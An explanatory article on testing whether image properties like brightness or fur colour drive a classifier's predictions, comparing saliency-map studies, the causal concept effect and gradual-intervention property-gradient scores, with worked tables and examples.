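To test whether brightness or contrast affects a prediction, one can change that property of the image and measure how much the prediction changes, without using a heatmap.

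### What people notice after seeing heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a network will do. They fine-tuned VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs and made the heatmaps with LRP-αβ. Sixty-four people with a technical background each predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven new pictures and a horse in seven others. For each new picture, they could study 12 similar training pictures with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12 pictures, and an independently chosen half saw the network's scores.

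People who saw heatmaps were right in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have been right in 71% of cases because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 pictures. The scores made no significant difference.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into features a heatmap could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, background, contrast, blur and lighting. Features of the first kind made up 83.9% of the answers from people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% from those who hadn't. Some of this difference comes from answers about the background, which a heatmap can also mark. The study also didn't measure whether lighting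 affected this network, so the people who mentioned it less may have been right.

The claim that brightness and contrast can't be tied to individual pixels is therefore the paper's argument rather than a measured result. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps lead people to overlook such properties, though they add that people may also blame brightness out of habit when it isn't the cause. They advise showing heatmaps together with measures of a picture's overall brightness or contrast, and with a measure of how strongly a feature affects a class in general. The second kind of measure is needed because a label such as "brightness: 0.3" shows users that a picture is dark, but not whether brightening it would have changed the classifier's prediction.

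### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure of this kind. For a property C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for picture I, and E is the average over pictures. "Do" means setting the property to that value in every picture and leaving everything else unchanged. For "brightness above some threshold", one of the paper's examples of a property, the effect would be the mean score with every picture set to bright minus the mean score with every picture set to dark.

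It is tempting to skip the editing and compare the photographs that happen to be bright with those that happen to be dark. This goes wrong when brightness and class occur together. Imagine a classifier that ignores brightness and gives every dog a dog score of 0.9 and every cat 0.1. Its test set has 50 dogs, 40 of them in bright pictures, and 50 cats, 10 of them in bright pictures:

| Pictures compared | Dogs | Cats | Mean dog score |
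|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that are bright | 40 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Photographs that are dark | 10 | 40 | 0.26 |
| All photographs, set to bright | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| All photographs, set to dark | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

The plain comparison gives a difference of 0.48, which comes entirely from the number of dogs in each group. The causal concept effect is 0, which is correct for this classifier.

An average effect of 0 doesn't always mean the property is unimportant, because opposite changes cancel. If more light makes both animals easier to recognise, it may raise the dog score by 0.2 for pictures of dogs and lower it by 0.2 for pictures of cats. The mean over both is 0, although light matters in every picture. Computing the effect separately for dogs and cats would reveal this.

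### Estimating the effect with generated pictures

Setting a property requires a way to edit it. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture, given the class and the value of the property. They tried two ways of using it:

- **Decoder only:** draw a random list of numbers, decode it once with the property and once without, and compare the classifier's scores for the two generated pictures.
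- **Encoder and decoder:** encode a real picture, decode it with the property reversed, and compare the classifier's scores for the real and the generated picture.

They tested both where they could also make the edit exactly. One dataset contained horizontal and vertical bars, with red or green as the property. Another contained bathrooms and showers, with or without an object that the researchers had pasted at a fixed position. By changing how often the property occurred in each class, they produced classifiers that relied on it to different degrees:

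| Dataset | Share with the property, by class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

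The decoder-only estimates are close to the true values in every row, while the plain comparison is always too high. In another test, 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the network still learned to ignore colour. TCAV, the concept-based method from the dog-breed study, gave colour a score of 1.0 even though its true effect was 0. A strong correlation between a property and a class in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses that property.

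The version with the encoder found only about half of the true effect in several rows, and almost none in the third. The paper gives no reason. Perhaps the encoded list still contained some of the original colour, so the decoder only partly reversed it. The shortfall matters because only this version can explain a particular photograph. The encoder version did better on coloured digits, where both versions came within 0.005 of true effects between 0.06 and 0.09.

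Nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier's predictions for photographs of celebrities. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative network, and the results were similar. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a known effect, since two generative networks can produce the same errors.

The main danger is that the generative network also learns from confounded pictures. If most of the dogs in its training set were outdoors, making a picture brighter may also add a lawn to it. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The first treats the class itself as the property, which should have a large effect. On the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless random label, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. They point out that failing a check suggests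 the estimate is seriously wrong, but passing both doesn't prove it is right.

### Gradual edits of a single photograph

An average over many images can also hide how the classifier behaved on the one a user cares about. Penzel and Denzler therefore change one property of a single image in many small steps and record the classifier's score at each step (*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, 2026).

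In two of their four sets of experiments they used an image-editing model, which takes a photograph and an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". Like other diffusion models, it produces a picture by removing noise in stages. At each stage it estimates the noise twice, with and without the instruction, and combines the estimates:

estimate = without + s × (with − without)

A larger s makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Raising s in small steps gives a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens.

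To summarise the classifier's response, Penzel and Denzler average the size of its slope over the series. They call the result the expected property gradient magnitude:

property-gradient score = (1/n) × Σ |slope at picture k|

The slope at a picture is the difference between the scores of its two neighbours, divided by the distance between them. The pictures at either end have only one neighbour, so their slopes use that neighbour and the picture itself. Suppose that five versions of a dog photograph receive these scores:

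| Brightness change | Dog score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.62 | (0.78 − 0.62) / 0.2 = 0.80 |
| −0.2 | 0.78 | (0.80 − 0.62) / 0.4 = 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.80 | (0.79 − 0.78) / 0.4 = 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | (0.55 − 0.80) / 0.4 = −0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | (0.55 − 0.79) / 0.2 = −1.20 |

Without their signs, the slopes average 0.62 per unit of brightness. The paper counts in steps, so it would report 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.124. (Averaging over the four gaps between neighbouring pictures gives a lower figure, 0.54 per unit.)

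The series shows that the classifier tolerates small changes in brightness but does badly with large ones in either direction. The slope at the original photograph is only 0.025, and the scores of the darkest and brightest versions differ by just 0.07, so either measurement alone would wrongly suggest that brightness hardly matters.

The score can also miss changes in the classifier's output. If the output alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 across the series, every picture except the first and last sits between two pictures with equal outputs and gets a slope of 0. In such cases, the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026) uses the difference between adjacent pictures instead.

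A high score can also come from erratic jumps, for example if the editing model adds a different flaw at each step. Penzel and Denzler check for this by shuffling the classifier's scores 10,000 times and recomputing the property-gradient score each time. A smooth response usually gives a lower value than its shuffled copies, because shuffling puts distant scores next to each other. If the original value is unusual enough (p < 0.01), they call the response significant. The test needs more than five pictures. Five scores have only 120 possible orders, and each order gives the same value as its reverse, so if ties count, p can't fall below 2/120, or about 0.017.

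### Cats and dogs with dark and light fur

Penzel and Denzler tested the method on three convolutional networks whose bias they controlled. They trained one on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. Each biased network correctly classified at least 92% of test pictures that had the same pairing of animal and colour as its training data, but the two networks managed only 46% and 48% on the opposite pairing, so both had clearly learned to use fur colour.

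They then edited a photograph of a light-furred dog. For the fur they made 92 versions, and in a separate series they darkened the background:

| Trained on | Fur: score per step | Fur: prediction changed? | Background: score per step | Background: prediction changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
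| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

If a classifier's output moves steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 pictures, its mean slope is about 1/92, or 0.011. Both biased classifiers have that value, so changing the fur colour moved their outputs almost all the way from one animal to the other. The ordinary classifier's 0.0099 is surprisingly close. It corresponds to a total movement of about 0.9, but the output never crossed 0.5, so it must have gone up and down. Because the score adds up movement in both directions, it can't distinguish this from a change in the predicted class. Plotting the outputs as well would show the difference.

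Averaged over the whole test set, the fur scores were 0.0009 to 0.0015 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0025 to 0.0047 for the biased ones, two to four times as high. A single photograph was not a good test of this difference.

All the responses in the table are significant, including the 0.00006 for the background, which amounts to a total movement of about half a percentage point in the prediction. The shuffling test can show that a response is orderly, but not that it is large enough to matter.

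The fur and background scores are also hard to compare. Steps are measured in s, and there is no common unit for "a little blacker" and "a little dimmer". If the fur went from white to black while the background lost only some of its light, fur would have scored higher even if the classifier were equally sensitive to both. Brightness and contrast are easier to compare because one can state how much the pixel values changed.

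### Comparison with heatmaps

Penzel and Denzler also compared their property-gradient score with six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, at predicting whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the attribution methods, they used the mean squared difference between the heatmaps before and after the edit. On the two biased cat-and-dog classifiers, the property-gradient score was correct in 82% and 84% of cases, compared with 57 to 68% for the heatmaps. On the ordinary classifier, the score was correct in 86% of cases and the heatmaps in about 85%.

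The comparison favored the property-gradient score, which was expected to do well because it is calculated from the same outputs whose change it has to predict. But the result shows that a large change in a heatmap is poor evidence of a large change in the prediction. Blackening the fur can change an Integrated Gradients heatmap through the formula alone, even when the prediction stays the same.

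The score was more informative about skin lesions, where the researchers knew of a real bias. In one widely used archive, many photographs of harmless moles show colourful patches on the skin beside the mole. Penzel and Denzler trained four networks on data in which half of the harmless cases had such patches, and four on data with none. They then blended patches into photographs of melanomas, raising the opacity from 0 to 1. For ResNet18, the score was 0.0053 after biased training and 0.0006 after unbiased. On average, adding the patch changed the biased network's prediction from melanoma to harmless. The other three networks also responded much more strongly after biased training.

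The networks trained without patches serve as a control. No camera would record a half-transparent patch, so adding one could disturb any classifier, whatever it had learned. The 0.0006 measures how much the edit disturbed a network that had no reason to use patches. Clark and colleagues needed a similar control for their watermark.

A network's reliance on a property can also differ between pictures and change during training. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), an earlier version of the work, studies networks trained to tell young faces from old ones. Turning one young person's hair grey changed the label predicted by a pretrained DenseNet121 at 86 of 101 points in its training, with large fluctuations in the score. For a second young person, grey hair made almost no difference to any network's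 prediction. Penzel and Denzler suspect that make-up, which also correlates with the label "young" in these photographs, mattered more in that picture.

### What the curve can and can't tell

These measurements use only the classifier's outputs, so the arithmetic of an attribution formula can't distort them. That leaves two of the three ways light can affect the heatmap, learned use and disturbed processing, and the shape of the curve can help tell them apart. If a classifier has learned that bright pictures show dogs, more light should raise the dog score for both dogs and cats. If extreme light merely disturbs the classifier, the scores should get worse in both directions, as in the five-picture example. The property-gradient score drops the signs, so it loses this information.

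The curve doesn't show where in the image the property had its effect. A score for brightness may reflect light on the dog, light on the wall behind it, or the relation between them. Heatmaps can supply some of this information. Before the fur edit, LIME marked the dog's head for both biased classifiers, with opposite signs, and after the edit the signs were reversed. The heatmap gives the location, and the reversal shows that colour was the property that mattered there. On their project page (Computer Vision Group Jena, 2026), the researchers recommend using the score to complement heatmaps, not replace them.

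Editing images one property at a time also can only test properties that someone has thought of, whereas a heatmap can draw attention to a watermark that nobody had noticed.

### When an edit changes something else

These measurements assume that each edit changes only one property, but an edit can easily change others. In the background series, the instruction was to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur unchanged. In one of the failures that Penzel and Denzler published, the animal changed but the background hardly did. In another, the background changed as intended, but a different animal appeared in front of it. In the hair experiment, strong edits added artefacts.

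Training the editing model better may not be enough to prevent this. A model can reproduce its training photographs perfectly and still make the wrong edit, because photographs show which properties occur together but not how changing one affects the others. If most grey-haired people in the training set have wrinkles, the model may add wrinkles when told to make the hair grey. The shuffling test won't detect this error, because wrinkles that deepen steadily produce an orderly response.

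The researchers check the edits mainly by looking at the pictures. According to the supplement, the fur scores on ten pictures checked this way were generally higher than the average over all the test pictures. Many of the unchecked edits may therefore have worked only in part, in which case the averages understate the effect of fur colour. But people can't see every change that affects a network. Where an object mask is available, one could also measure how much the animal's pixels changed in edits meant to change only the background. Another check would be to give the editing model an instruction that should leave the picture unchanged and see whether the classifier's score changes.

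When the background instructions failed, Penzel and Denzler used ordinary image processing instead. They assumed the animal was in the middle and multiplied the pixels by a factor that grew stronger towards the edges. This was more predictable, but it could still change the animal as well as the background, because animals aren't always in the middle. For some of the dogs, strong edits made even the ordinary classifier predict "cat", and the researchers suspect that the edits had altered the animal.

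### Other ways to make the series

For most image conditions, an editing model is unnecessary:

| Source of the pictures | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | Light, focus, viewing angle | Requires the original object |
| Image processing | Brightness, contrast, blur or colour cast of the whole picture | Can't relight the scene or move a shadow |
| Rendered scenes | Shadows, direction of light, background | The classifier may respond differently to renderings |
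| Editing model | Fur colour and other properties that are hard to program | May change other properties |

The project page recommends taking new photographs where feasible, because they allow full control. Penzel and Denzler took some to test CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture. They rotated three toy animals on a turntable, so only the viewing angle changed. The score for the correct animal was highest from the side and lowest from the front or back. A dimmable lamp would produce the same kind of series for brightness if the camera's exposure stayed fixed.

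Image processing is the obvious choice for a photograph that already exists. Clark and colleagues set the lightness of their animal and vehicle pictures this way, so they could have reported the causal concept effect of lightness alongside their heatmap measurements. The edit is exact and repeatable, but pixel values cannot exceed 1. Adding 0.4 turns both fur at 0.8 and a highlight at 0.9 into 1, which erases the texture between them. The fall to 0.55 at the bright end of the five-picture example could therefore come from lost detail rather than brightness itself. Smaller changes avoid this, and so does starting from the camera's raw file, which usually preserves more highlight detail.

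A renderer can move the sun and so change the shadows in a scene, which multiplying or adding to pixel values can't do. Penzel and Denzler prefer to edit real inputs because a classifier trained on photographs may respond differently to synthetic ones. The traffic-sign networks trained on real photographs did make more mistakes on rendered signs. One way to judge how much this matters is to dim the same scene twice, once by turning down the light in the renderer and once by multiplying the pixels of the finished picture. If the two prediction curves agree with each other and with the curve for a similar real photograph, the renderer is probably safe to use for shadows.
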